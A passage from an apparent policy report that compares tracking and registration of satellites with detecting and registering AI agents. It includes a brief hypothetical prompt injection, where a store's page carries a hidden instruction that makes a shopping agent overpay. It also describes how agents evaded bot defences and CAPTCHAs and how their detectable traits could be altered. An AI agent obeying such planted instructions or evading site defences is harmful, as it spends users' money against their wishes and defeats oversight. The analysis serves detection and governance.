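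A certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the approved software, but the store would need evidence that the agent was really running it. Some computers have secure chips that can sign a report of what they have loaded. Such a report might be enough for a small program on one machine, but it would provide little evidence about an agent that sends its hardest decisions to another company's model, because that company could change the model without altering anything on the first machine.

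### Valid identity and safe behaviour

A valid identity does not show that an agent will behave safely. Valenzuela warns in *The Agent Identity Problem* that agents can pass identity checks and carry valid tokens while acting in ways that existing security controls weren't designed to catch. The malicious agent that got through SAGA's tests also had valid credentials.

ANS would go further by testing whether agents can do what they claim. If an agent claimed to judge whether a piece of writing was positive or negative, the directory could send it a text with a known answer and withdraw its registration if it did badly. Such tests would expose some false claims, but they wouldn't reveal whether an agent that judges a text correctly then leaks it to a competitor.

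A dishonest store could turn Anna's own agent against her even if the agent's key were secure and its software unchanged. The store might hide an instruction in its product page telling any visiting agent to choose the most expensive shoes it can afford. The agent might then pay €119 for a pair worth €40. Its signature would be genuine and the purchase within its limit, so no identity check would stop the sale.

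## Finding what nobody declared

Beacons and credentials help only when an owner wants others to recognise a satellite or an agent. Someone has to search for everything else. The US government has kept a catalogue of objects in orbit since the late 1950s, and the dead satellites, spent stages and fragments on it do nothing to help their trackers. Schumacher (1996), in *Prospects for Improving the Space Catalog*, called this work a prime example of "non-cooperative tracking".

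### From a radar echo to a catalogue entry

The US Space Surveillance Network is a worldwide set of radars and telescopes. The Space Review's *The numbers game*, written in 2009 by a former trainer of the catalogue's analysts, describes how a new satellite is added to the catalogue. Infrared satellites built to warn of missile attacks detect the launch. Analysts use the latitude of the launch site and the rocket's heading to calculate the tilt of the orbit, which tells them which sensors the satellite will pass over. They alert those sites, and the first one to detect the satellite records a series of observations, called a track, as it crosses the sky.

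They then fit an orbit to the track. An orbit has six unknowns, three for the satellite's position and three for its velocity. A radar measures a distance and two angles each time, so two good observations can give a first estimate, but it is poor because a single track covers only a short stretch of the orbit. Other sites use the estimate to look for the satellite further along its orbit, and each new track improves the fit. Once the orbit is accurate enough, the satellite gets its catalogue number.

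From then on the network only makes spot checks. It predicts where each object should be, looks there from time to time, and calculates a new orbit when the old one no longer fits the observations. Satellite Times, in an older account, reported that the network made up to 80,000 observations a day, which was still too few to follow everything continuously. Some of the network's telescopes can work only on clear nights.

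Software compares each incoming track with the predicted positions of objects already in the catalogue. If one fits, the software uses the track to update that object's orbit. If none does, it puts the track in a file of uncorrelated tracks in case a later observation explains it.

### Why trackers can find an object again

All this depends on physics. An object in orbit can't stop or turn unless a force acts on it, and analysts can calculate most of the forces reasonably well. Even the errors grow in a regular way. If the estimate of the orbit's average radius is wrong by δa, the object will run ahead of or behind its predicted position by

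shift per orbit = 3π × δa

Suppose the first estimate of the orbit's radius is wrong by 100 metres. The object will be about 940 metres from its predicted position after one orbit and about 14 km away after a day, or 15 orbits. Seen from a radar 1,000 km away, 14 km spans less than one degree of sky, so the radar can find the object by searching a small area. If this second sighting measures the 14 km gap to within 100 metres, the error in the radius falls from 100 metres to less than one metre.

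Real orbits are less regular because the Earth isn't a perfect sphere and the drag of the upper atmosphere varies with the Sun's activity. An engineer quoted in the space-news outlet Payload's *Regulating Orbital Debris, Part Three* (2022) describes an object's position as a "bubble of uncertainty". A satellite with an engine can also change its orbit, and at that time American operators didn't have to report manoeuvres. After a large manoeuvre, trackers may fail to recognise the satellite and file its track as uncorrelated. But every burn uses up fuel, and a short burn changes the satellite's velocity but not its position, so the new orbit starts from a point on the old one and analysts know roughly where to search.

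Some debris moves too erratically for this to work. The Space Review gives the example of a piece of reflective foil whose orbit fluctuates wildly because the push of sunlight changes as the foil turns.

### What the sensors miss

Trackers can reliably follow objects down to about ten centimetres across in low orbit and about a metre in geostationary orbit, which is much further away. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability Part I*, report that the Space Fence, an American radar that became operational in March 2020, can track some objects smaller than ten centimetres.

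Detecting an object is easier than tracking it. In 2009, according to The Space Review, two American research radars could detect pieces of debris as small as a few millimetres across, but they collected only a few hundred hours of data a year. Unless another sensor detects the same piece soon afterwards, nobody can predict where it will be next.

ESA's statistical model estimates that 54,000 objects larger than ten centimetres were in orbit in August 2024, along with 1.2 million pieces between one and ten centimetres. Surveillance networks regularly track about 47,360 objects of all sizes. The model and the tracking count differ in date and coverage, but together they suggest that the networks track most of the large objects. They track only a tiny share of the smaller pieces. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that even a one-centimetre piece of aluminium hitting a satellite at 14 km per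 second releases as much energy as 30 grams of TNT, roughly a small hand grenade. Researchers estimate the amount of the smallest debris partly from the holes and craters in satellites that have come back to Earth.

Coverage also depends on where the sensors are. In 2009 the American network had none in the Southern Hemisphere or on the Eurasian and African mainland, according to The Space Review. Companies now run their own sensors. LeoLabs uses radar, ExoAnalytic Solutions and Slingshot Aerospace use telescopes, and Kratos listens for satellites' radio signals. The European Union has a tracking programme, and Russia and China have similar capabilities. Even so, D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Space Safety and Sustainability Part II*, consider infrequent observation a key problem, and they recommend adding sensors in orbit to those on the ground.

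Additional observers also find objects that the main network doesn't list. Most of the fragments that ESA linked to new break-ups in 2025 were missing from the American catalogue, and ESA learned of them from other networks and companies.

The United States publishes much of its catalogue on a free website, Space-Track, but withholds some of it. McDowell notes in *GCAT*, the guide to his own catalogue, that for certain American and allied military satellites the public version usually gives a cover name and launch date but no orbit. Amateurs with binoculars and stopwatches track many of these satellites anyway, since a government can't stop other people from observing them.

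### Tracked but unidentified

To find the source of an unidentified fragment, an analyst has to calculate its orbit backwards, sometimes through decades, and look for a break-up that could have produced it. The American catalogue has traditionally listed an object only after analysts have traced it to a launch. In July 2009 the network was tracking more than 19,000 objects, but fewer than 14,800 of them were in the catalogue.

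Trackers call objects of unknown origin "analyst objects". The US military reported 17,600 of them in February 2022, and McDowell could find usable public orbits for fewer than 700. Better sensors tend to lengthen this list, because a newly visible fragment has no tracking history to show where it came from. ESA reports that the number of unidentified objects rose again in 2025.

Uncorrelated tracks are much weaker evidence than analyst objects, and the number of tracks is not a count of hidden objects. In 2009 the network was collecting about 100,000 a year, mostly from small pieces that a sensor detected once and then lost. Others came from software errors, faulty readings or a site using an out-of-date catalogue.

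Even a catalogued satellite may have the wrong name. McDowell points out that a catalogue number belongs to whatever object the trackers are following, and that its link to a particular satellite is an inference. Two objects' numbers sometimes get swapped. According to The Space Review, trackers have discovered some mistakes only when a supposed piece of debris began to manoeuvre.

### Watching for agents at websites

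The closest equivalent to radar for AI agents is probably a website that records how its visitors connect and behave. In 2026, two research teams tested this approach with honeypots, websites built only to attract and record visits.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to their honeypots: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They also sent ordinary scraping and browser-automation programs and, for comparison, visited the sites themselves. They collected 1,383 usable visits in January and February 2026.

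For each visit, they recorded the internet address, how the visitor's software set up an encrypted connection, and browser details such as screen size and the reported number of processor cores. They then trained a program on 80% of the visits and used it to classify each of the rest as a human or a specific tool.

| Evidence used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption set-up | 45.4% |
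| Internet address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Each test covered about 274 visits, so 99.3% means roughly two mistakes. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always reported the same unusual screen size, and its encryption set-up alone identified it. Agents running on the user's own computer were harder to spot because they shared the user's address and often had the same encryption set-up as an ordinary browser.

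Attempts to disguise agents often made them easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a notification setting that no normal browser uses. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with a bad reputation, although its ordinary cloud version mostly avoided them.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, also compared the behaviour of agents and people. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum, and they recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. People moved the mouse along a path, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets. Three agents pasted text instead of typing it, and those that typed did so far faster and more evenly than people.

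Wang and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Browser details alone scored 0.82, behaviour alone 0.999, and the two together 1.0. Browser details scored lower mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could look identical when they ran on the same kind of computer. The combined method needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance, so an agent that makes one quick visit may escape notice, as a small piece of debris may if it crosses a radar beam only once.

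Websites' existing defences did much worse. Of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence, including a puzzle meant to keep out bots, when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Sites may therefore be able to recognise an agent from their records but not keep it out.

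### How much to trust the error rates

Both teams tested their programs on the same agents they had trained them on, which inflates the results. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training and tested on it, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. Neither team's tests show how its program would handle an agent it had never seen, and Wang and colleagues say their program can't identify such an agent as a distinct one.

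There is even less evidence on false alarms. All the human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from the researchers' own two computers. Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions and kept about 109 of them for testing. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 109 independent sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, and these sessions weren't independent, because each student repeated the same tasks.

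An error rate of a few per cent matters a great deal on a busy site. Suppose that agents make 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 daily visits, and that its detector correctly classifies 99% of visits by agents and 99% of visits by people. It would flag 990 visits by agents and 990 by people, so half of its alarms would be false. If the shop blocked every flagged visit, it would turn away as many customers as agents.

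It is also not certain what these programs detect. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) traces the telltale signs to the software that operates the browser, particularly a widely used tool called Playwright, rather than to the AI model's reasoning. An ordinary script that uses Playwright could leave similar signs, while an agent that used the mouse and keyboard more like a person might not. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that scripts can pose as agents by using tools made for agents. Telling automated visits from human ones is therefore easier than telling an AI agent from a simple bot.

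*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by identifying the model from the actions it chooses. All the agents in a given experiment use the same browser software and have the same actions available, so differences between products can't reveal the model. Such a method could help an investigator work out which developer's model was involved, but it wouldn't show who was using it.

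### Searching the internet for agents

A honeypot records only the agents that visit it. An internet scan searches for agents by sending a short message to one address after another and noting which ones answer like known agent software. IPv4, the older and still common address system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. At a million messages a second, a scanner could try them all in about 72 minutes.

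But a scan finds only software that accepts connections from unknown computers. An agent on a home computer normally sits behind a router that blocks those connections, but it can still browse the web and send email. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses to scan them all. Researchers would also have to check each response, since one address might belong to an abandoned test and another to a service running thousands of instances. Scans would be most useful for finding agents that their owners have left exposed by mistake.

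### Copying, moving and renaming

Trackers can use a satellite's orbit to predict where it will be tomorrow. An agent's fingerprint, the combination of technical and behavioural details that a website records, describes only how the agent looked on its last visit, so trackers can't use it to predict when the agent will return or which site it will visit next.

An agent can easily change its network address. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, the ordinary cloud version of BrowserUse reached the honeypots through 35 different networks, and Skyvern used 34. Both advertise a service that sends their traffic through household internet connections, and only 1% or 2% of the addresses they used looked like they belonged to data centres. If a website blocked an address after one visit, the same agent would probably return from another.

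Copying is a bigger problem, because two copies of an agent can have identical fingerprints. Two satellites can't occupy the same point in the same orbit, so a precise position identifies a particular satellite, at least once they have drifted apart. A website might recognise a visitor as Browser Use, but this is more like recognising a make of satellite than a particular one. Counting fingerprints would show which products were in use but reveal very little about how many instances were running.

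Fingerprints also go out of date. Several tools changed noticeably during the four months of Fayolle and colleagues' study, and ChatGPT Agent's browser details changed during Wang and colleagues' experiments. Unlike debris, agents get software updates, so a catalogue of their fingerprints would need constant retesting, and a developer could quickly make much of it useless.

The physics of tracking debris doesn't apply to AI agents, but undeclared agents may still be detectable because they need a model and a computer to run.

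### Records held by model providers and hosts

Most agents send their requests to a model that runs on a company's servers. Even when Fayolle and colleagues ran agents on their own computers, most of the set-ups relied on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a customer runs 1,000 copies of an agent through 35 networks, the copies may look like unrelated visitors to the websites, but the model provider may see one account making an unusual number of requests.

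A provider can therefore connect visits that no website could. It can record the account, the time, the instructions and often the results that the agent sends back for the model to interpret. A cloud host knows who pays for the computer and can see which addresses the agent contacts. It can't necessarily read encrypted messages, but *Known By Their Actions* cites research which found that some agent applications leave distinctive patterns in network traffic. A host might be able to recognise these patterns without reading the messages.

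These records have gaps. A software company that resells access to a model may look like one customer even if it serves thousands. An agent can send half its requests to one provider and half to another, so neither sees the whole task. A scammer can open an account with a stolen card. A provider may also be unable to tell whether a request comes from an agent or a person using a chatbot, especially if another company's software carries out the actions.

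Observers of AI agents are also less independent than observers of satellites. The United States can track a Russian satellite by radar without asking Russia or the satellite's manufacturer. Only an AI provider can read its logs, unless it shares them or a law makes it do so, and it may not want to publicise harm done with its product. The logs also contain customers' private business. A regulator might reasonably ask a provider which account was behind a particular attack, but a standing right to search everyone's requests would be mass surveillance.

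Despite these limits, provider and host records are the best available substitute for tracking data on AI agents. They don't depend on the owner's honesty, and an agent stays in them even if its name or internet address changes.

### Open-weight models on private machines

The substitute fails when no provider is involved, as can happen with an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Who can observe an agent built on the model then depends on where the agent's owner runs it.

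| Model | Where everything else runs | What the model provider can see | What a host can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers | Cloud service | Account and requests | Paying customer, computing and connections |
| On a provider's servers | User's own computer | Account and requests | Nothing, as there is no host |
| Open-weight, on a rented server | The same server | Nothing | Paying customer, computing and connections |
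| Open-weight, on the user's own computer | The same computer | Nothing | Nothing, as there is no host |

In the last case, the only outsiders who can observe the agent are the internet company that carries its traffic and the websites, banks or people it deals with. Even they may have trouble recognising it, because someone who runs open-source software can rewrite the parts that make it recognisable. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern often typed with a fixed gap of ten milliseconds between keys, and found the same number in its published code, where any user could replace it with longer and more varied gaps. The agents they tested weren't trying to hide, so the near-perfect detection scores reveal little about how easily an agent could be detected if its owner wanted to hide it.

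More sensors would help much less in finding undeclared agents than they do in finding orbital debris. A better radar detects smaller debris, and once several tracking stations have detected a fragment, they can usually keep following it. But a website with a better detector can catch an agent only during its visit, and the owner can change the software before the next one. An agent that works on its owner's files may never contact anyone who could notice it.

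Most harm that would worry a regulator involves contact with somebody else, though. A scammer's agent has to reach its victims and collect the money, usually through a telephone company, an email service or a bank. These businesses may never learn which model the agent uses or where it runs, but they can record what it does and refuse to serve it.

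## How complete registers are and why entries are missing

Researchers can measure how complete the UN Register is by comparing it with independent lists of satellites. Perek's *The 1976 Registration Convention* (1998) did this for functional satellites launched between November 1986 and the end of 1996, and found that governments had registered 1,225 of 1,297. A UN report had found that a higher share was registered in the ten years before that, and Perek called the rise in unregistered satellites alarming.

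Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, counted every payload launched from 1957 to the end of 2016 and found that States had registered 7,106 of the 7,575 by December 2017. In June 2024 UNOOSA's Online Index listed about 16,500 registered objects and 2,000 unregistered ones, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues. In February 2026 UNOOSA put the registered share at about 85%, without giving the underlying counts.

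| Launches covered | Satellites | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,474 | 1,438 | 97.6% |
| November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,297 | 1,225 | 94.5% |
| All to the end of 2016 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% |
| All to June 2024 | About 18,500 | About 16,500 | Roughly 90% |
| All to early 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 85% |

### Why the percentages aren't strictly comparable

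Perek's figures each cover about ten years of launches, while the later ones go back to the start of the space age, so decades of well-registered satellites keep the later percentages high. Between the end of 2016 and June 2024, the total grew by about 10,900 and the number registered by about 9,400, which suggests that 86% of the additions were registered. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from different lists.

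The share of payloads counted as registered also depends on the date of the count, because registrations take time to appear in public documents. In July 2017 these documents covered only 35% of the 226 payloads launched in 2015 and 15% of the 221 launched in 2016. By December UNOOSA had added recent American, Russian and Chinese data to its database, and only 60 payloads from 2016 were still unregistered. Because of these delays, Jakhu and colleagues based their main analysis on launches up to the end of 2014, of which 94.6% were registered. Including launches up to April 2016 would have lowered the share to 92%.

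Delays lower the percentage of satellites that are registered more when launches are increasing. ESA counted over 4,000 new payloads in orbit in 2025, but UNOOSA registered 2,636 satellites that year. The difference of about 1,400 could explain most of the fall from 90% to 85%. Some of the missing satellites are probably in the 24 submissions that UNOOSA was still processing in February 2026, so the fall isn't evidence that governments have become less willing to register.

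Researchers also have to decide what counts as a satellite. *Complications*, a guide to the difficult cases in McDowell's count, identifies 52 doubtful objects among about 6,500. They include experiments attached to spent rocket stages, packages for space burials, and parts of the International Space Station that went up as Space Shuttle cargo. Perek had a similar problem with satellites that a government mentioned only in passing. But the 52 objects are less than 1% of the total, so they can't account for much of the decline.

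### How UNOOSA finds unregistered satellites

UNOOSA's Online Index also lists satellites that States have left out of the Register. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues explain that UNOOSA finds these mainly through the American catalogue on Space-Track, ESA's database DISCOS, national registries, and notices from governments about other countries' objects. It also uses press reports, blogs and operators' websites. The index uses a colour code to distinguish registered from unregistered objects.

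This comparison can't reveal a satellite that is missing from every source. In 1995 Japan launched a German satellite called EXPRESS, which circled the Earth several times without getting an entry in the American catalogue or an international designation. *Complications* reports that the evidence that it had orbited became unequivocal only after people discovered it had come down in Ghana. If nobody had found it, it would probably not have been counted as a missing entry.

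### Why satellites are missing

In *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, McDowell gives a suspected reason for each of the 469 payloads still unregistered in December 2017. The accompanying table, *Unregistered Satellites*, groups them as follows.

| Suspected reason | Payloads | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 140 | 30% | 21 American payloads launched in September and December 2013 |
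| Judged out of scope | 87 | 19% | Instrument packages not considered full satellites |
| Disputed responsibility | 76 | 16% | Satellites of international organisations |
| State not yet registering | 66 | 14% | Satellites of Iran, Singapore and Vietnam |
| No recent submission | 63 | 13% | 15 Israeli satellites |
| Probable deliberate omission | 20 | 4% | Two Soviet weapons tests in 1966 |
| Unexplained gaps | 17 | 4% | Seven Italian satellites |

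Many of the oversights were clerical errors. Eleven Soviet satellites from July and August 1970 are missing from the register, apparently because a document was never sent or got lost. ESA forgot to register any of its launches from 2011 and 2012. The United States left out Iridium 33, which was launched on a foreign rocket and collided with a dead Russian satellite in 2009. Perek had already noted an earlier collision in which the working satellite was unregistered at the time.

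The 87 out-of-scope payloads include 32 American satellites that fell back to Earth before the General Assembly asked for registrations in 1961. Another 43 were instrument packages or small satellites released from larger ones. If none of the 87 needed an entry, the registered share rises from 93.8% to 94.9%.

More than half of the disputed satellites belonged to Intelsat and Inmarsat, which were then intergovernmental organisations. The United States registered Intelsat's satellites until 1981 and then stopped, apparently because it thought Intelsat should register them itself. Intelsat never accepted the convention's obligations, so nobody registered its later satellites. Fourteen satellites of Galileo, Europe's navigation system, were missing for a similar reason. The European Union owned them and ESA acted as its technical agent, but neither registered them.

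Perek found that most of the unregistered satellites belonged to States or organisations outside the convention. In McDowell's count, States that had not yet begun registering account for only 14% of the missing entries, or 23% with Intelsat and Inmarsat included. Most of the others come from governments that register satellites but missed some, fell behind, or expected someone else to register them.

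The 4% for deliberate omission is probably too low. McDowell and his co-authors inferred the reasons from the satellites' histories, and their table puts a question mark beside four American military satellites listed as oversights. Any satellite that a government hid successfully would also be missing from the count. But even if there were three times as many deliberate omissions, oversights would still outnumber them by more than two to one. The number of oversights is also uncertain, because it rose from 71 to 140 when the researchers added two more years of launches, and the registrations of some newer satellites may only have been late.

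### NSS-6 and NSS-7

NSS-6 and NSS-7 were commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. The American company Lockheed Martin built both for New Skies, a Dutch company. The French company Arianespace launched them from French territory in 2002, and New Skies became their owner only once they were in orbit.

UNOOSA's Online Index listed the satellites as unregistered and marked them "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in a diplomatic note, published as the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It argued that the people who had launched the satellites and put them in position weren't under Dutch jurisdiction, so the Netherlands wasn't a launching State and had no duty to register them. But it accepted responsibility for their operation and said it had jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty.

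Those statements are hard to reconcile because Article VIII gives those powers to the State of registry, which the Netherlands had just denied being. EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space?* argues that the Netherlands was a launching State because New Skies "procured" the launches by ordering the satellites and accepting delivery. Jakhu and colleagues point out that New Skies' own press releases at the time of launch described the satellites as its own.

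Critics of the Dutch reading have the better argument, because New Skies ordered the two satellites before launch and knew that someone would have to launch them. The reading has some basis in the treaty, which refers to procuring a launch and not to buying a satellite, and it would be convincing if New Skies had bought satellites that were already in orbit for somebody else.

France was clearly a launching State, since the rockets took off from its territory, but it left both satellites out of its otherwise thorough filings. *Complications* eventually assigned them to France, on the grounds that a State that didn't want the responsibility should have made sure another State accepted it.

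The Netherlands later listed the satellites in its national registry and sent information about them to the UN, but under an article of the Outer Space Treaty that encourages States to share information about their activities. It reported the retirement of NSS-6 in *Note verbale dated 13 October 2023* (UNOOSA, 2023). NSS-7 moved to a disposal orbit in January 2024, almost 22 years after launch. *Note verbale dated 24 April 2024* (United Nations, 2024), which announced the move, still has "No" in the field for UN registration. If NSS-7 had damaged another country's satellite, that country could have brought a claim against France, but the Register had no entry for NSS-7 naming France as a launching State.

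### Late, vague and false entries

A satellite counts as registered in these percentages even if its entry was late or incomplete. Jakhu and colleagues found about 140 satellites that States had registered ten years or more after launch. The United States took 24 years to register USA 72, a secret military satellite, and left its orbit out of the entry.

Researchers checked 6,586 registered satellites and found that 545 had no orbital data. This matters little for the 156 that had gone into deep space or were escaping Earth's gravity, or for the 81 in geostationary orbit, where orbits are similar. Of the 545, 237 were American, and the omissions included both civilian and military satellites. Vague descriptions of a satellite's function are even more common than missing orbital data, though France openly registered its Elisa satellites as listening satellites.

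False entries can do more harm than missing ones. The United States registered four secret satellites only as debris, although observers had seen them manoeuvring. Someone who reads that an object is debris has little reason to suspect that it is a working satellite. For another secret satellite, USA 197, the United States declared the orbit that the rocket had briefly followed before releasing the satellite.

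Other errors look like carelessness. Several American entries apparently give heights in nautical miles but label them as kilometres, and others seem to measure height from the centre of the Earth. The Register also includes satellites that never reached space. China registered one from a failed launch in 1974, and the United States registered a burial payload that had been removed from its rocket before launch. Comparing names with a tracking catalogue can reveal these entries, but someone has to watch how an object moves to discover that it is a satellite registered as debris.

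### What the developers of agents disclose

No list of AI agents is complete enough to check a register against, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* measures how much developers disclose about 30 prominent products. Its researchers looked for 45 facts about each product, or 1,350 in all, using information available up to 31 December 2025. They found no information for 227 of these facts, about 17%.

The gaps were much larger for safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in one. Only four products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, not just its underlying model. An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the findings,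 but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Many of these agents are also hard to recognise. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Seven published a stable software name and a range of internet addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

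Some agents go unidentified because their developers dispute which rules apply. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant, and so needn't follow the instructions that websites leave for automated visitors. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's position is more like a government's decision that an instrument package doesn't need to be registered than an attempt to hide a satellite, though the website isn't told about the agent, whatever the reason.

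These figures don't measure what share of all agents a register would cover. The researchers started with 95 candidates and excluded companies' internal agents and those with a single specialised use. Another list has more than 600 products. The 30 agents they chose mostly come from large or well-known developers, and smaller developers may well disclose less.

### Public registers of algorithms

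Governments' registers of their own algorithms are better evidence of compliance, because it is known which public bodies must contribute. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a standard form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The standard dates from early 2022, and the government announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

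The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records as of 8 May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. So more than two years of mostly voluntary reporting had produced only about six. Making reporting mandatory evidently helped, but not immediately. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to adopt the standard, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Digital Governance Story* that agreement at a meeting didn't mean teams would submit their records straight away.

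By early 2026 the number had risen to 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The government had also met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments as of March 2025. But the target excluded the public bodies attached to departments. Tools that nobody had identified couldn't count as missing either, because the government has no equivalent of a tracking catalogue to check its list against.

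The Netherlands launched its Algorithm Register in early 2022. For *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. The 433 included 167 experiments. Even if no experiment needed an entry and all 22 registered systems were in regular use, the register would have covered only about 8% of the other 266.

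The government replied, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that some systems didn't need an entry, such as experiments with no effect on citizens or businesses. It added that finding, assessing and registering systems took time and staff, and that all ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. These explanations are reasonable for some of the gap, but the auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Some systems judged out of scope may therefore be ones their owners would prefer not to register.

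By September 2025 the register contained 1,000 algorithms, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). This can't be compared directly with the auditors' 433 systems, because the register also includes local authorities and algorithms that aren't AI. More useful figures come from the tax administration, which in 2025 had identified 84 algorithms as candidates for publication and dealt with 39 of them, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer. Those 39 became 35 entries because the administration grouped some together. It had scheduled the rest for publication, so most of these gaps were a backlog rather than a refusal.

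### Estimating completeness from two incomplete lists

UNOOSA can work out what share of satellites are registered, because trackers find nearly all of them. A regulator couldn't do this for AI agents, since both its register and any list of observed agents would have large gaps. But it could estimate the total number of agents from the overlap between the two lists. Biologists estimate fish populations with a similar method, called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

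Suppose a register lists 8,000 agents, counted by deployment, and observers separately find 5,000 over the same period. When the regulator compares the lists, 2,000 agents are on both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 8,000 × 5,000 / 2,000 = 20,000

Here n₁ is the number of agents registered, n₂ the number observed, and m the number on both lists. Of the 5,000 observed agents, 2,000, or 40%, were registered. If the observed agents are typical, about 40% of all agents are registered, and since 8,000 are registered, the total is about 20,000. The two lists together contain 11,000 different agents, which leaves an estimated 9,000 on neither.

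With numbers this large, the estimate would usually fall between about 19,400 and 20,600 if chance were the only source of error. The greater danger is that the observed agents aren't typical. A scammer who avoids registering will probably also try to avoid observation. If another 10,000 agents ran on private machines and never appeared on either list, the formula would still give 20,000, but the true total would be 30,000 and the register would cover only 27% of it.

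The estimate can be far too low even if no agent is invisible. In the next example, each commercial agent has a 70% chance of registering and a separate 40% chance of being seen. For each private agent, both chances are 5%.

| Type of agent | True number | Registered | Observed | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 10,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Private | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
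| All | 30,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,850 |

The lists are the same length as before, but the formula now gives a total of about 14,000 agents, less than half the true number. It also gives the register's coverage as 57%, when the true figure is 27%. The overlap consists almost entirely of commercial agents, which are much more likely to be on either list, and this makes both lists look more complete than they are.

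A regulator could correct this by estimating each group separately. For commercial agents, 7,000 × 4,000 / 2,800 gives 10,000, and for private ones, 1,000 × 1,000 / 50 gives 20,000. But observers would have to tell which group each agent belonged to, and a few mistakes could change the private estimate a lot because only 50 private agents are on both lists. This method also can't count agents that have no chance of appearing on one of the lists.

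Matching errors, by contrast, usually make the estimate too high. If observers in the original example failed to recognise 500 of the 2,000 registered agents they had seen, the overlap would fall to 1,500 and the estimate rise to about 26,700. Counting one unregistered agent several times because it changed its internet address would also raise the estimate. The regulator could measure such errors by having researchers run a few hundred test agents, some registered and some not, and checking how many the observers found and matched correctly. This test would probably understate the errors for scammers' agents, unless the researchers tried equally hard to hide theirs.

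## What makes owners register

The Registration Convention sets no penalty for a State that fails to register a satellite. It also has no check on what States submit and no recourse if they submit nothing, as Allison (2023) points out in *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*. Yet States had registered about 90% of satellites by June 2024, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues.

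By that date the United States had made about 58% of the entries and the Soviet Union and Russia another 22%, so the overall rate depends heavily on whether the American and Russian governments keep filing. These shares don't explain why a start-up or a university gives its government the information.

### Licences and launch access

Companies mostly supply the information because they need a licence, and they can do so knowing almost nothing about the treaty. In the United States, the Department of Transportation oversees commercial launches and passes their details to the State Department, which adds details of military and NASA launches and sends everything to the UN.

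Several governments told UNOOSA that they won't authorise a launch until the countries involved have agreed which of them will register the satellite. One requires its companies to get a permit wherever they launch, so they can't avoid the rule by going abroad.

Launch companies add a check when they ask in advance which State will register a satellite. In one case, a government promised the launch company in writing that it would register its CubeSat, which had been offered a free launch. In China, if a foreign customer owns the satellite, the Chinese company that sold the launch must enter the satellite in the national registry.

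These checks work because satellites have few ways to reach orbit. More than 100 States and organisations have registered objects, but only about a dozen countries have launched satellites from their own territory. Students who build a CubeSat without telling their government still need a rocket to put it into orbit.

Operators have to supply the actual orbital data once the satellite is in orbit, when the launch company no longer has leverage over them. A regulator can still threaten an operator's licence, but one registration authority told UNOOSA that it had no power to inspect or verify anything. Some countries also exempt military and other government satellites from licensing, so licensing, the most effective check, doesn't apply to the satellites that governments most want to hide.

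### Reputation and reminders

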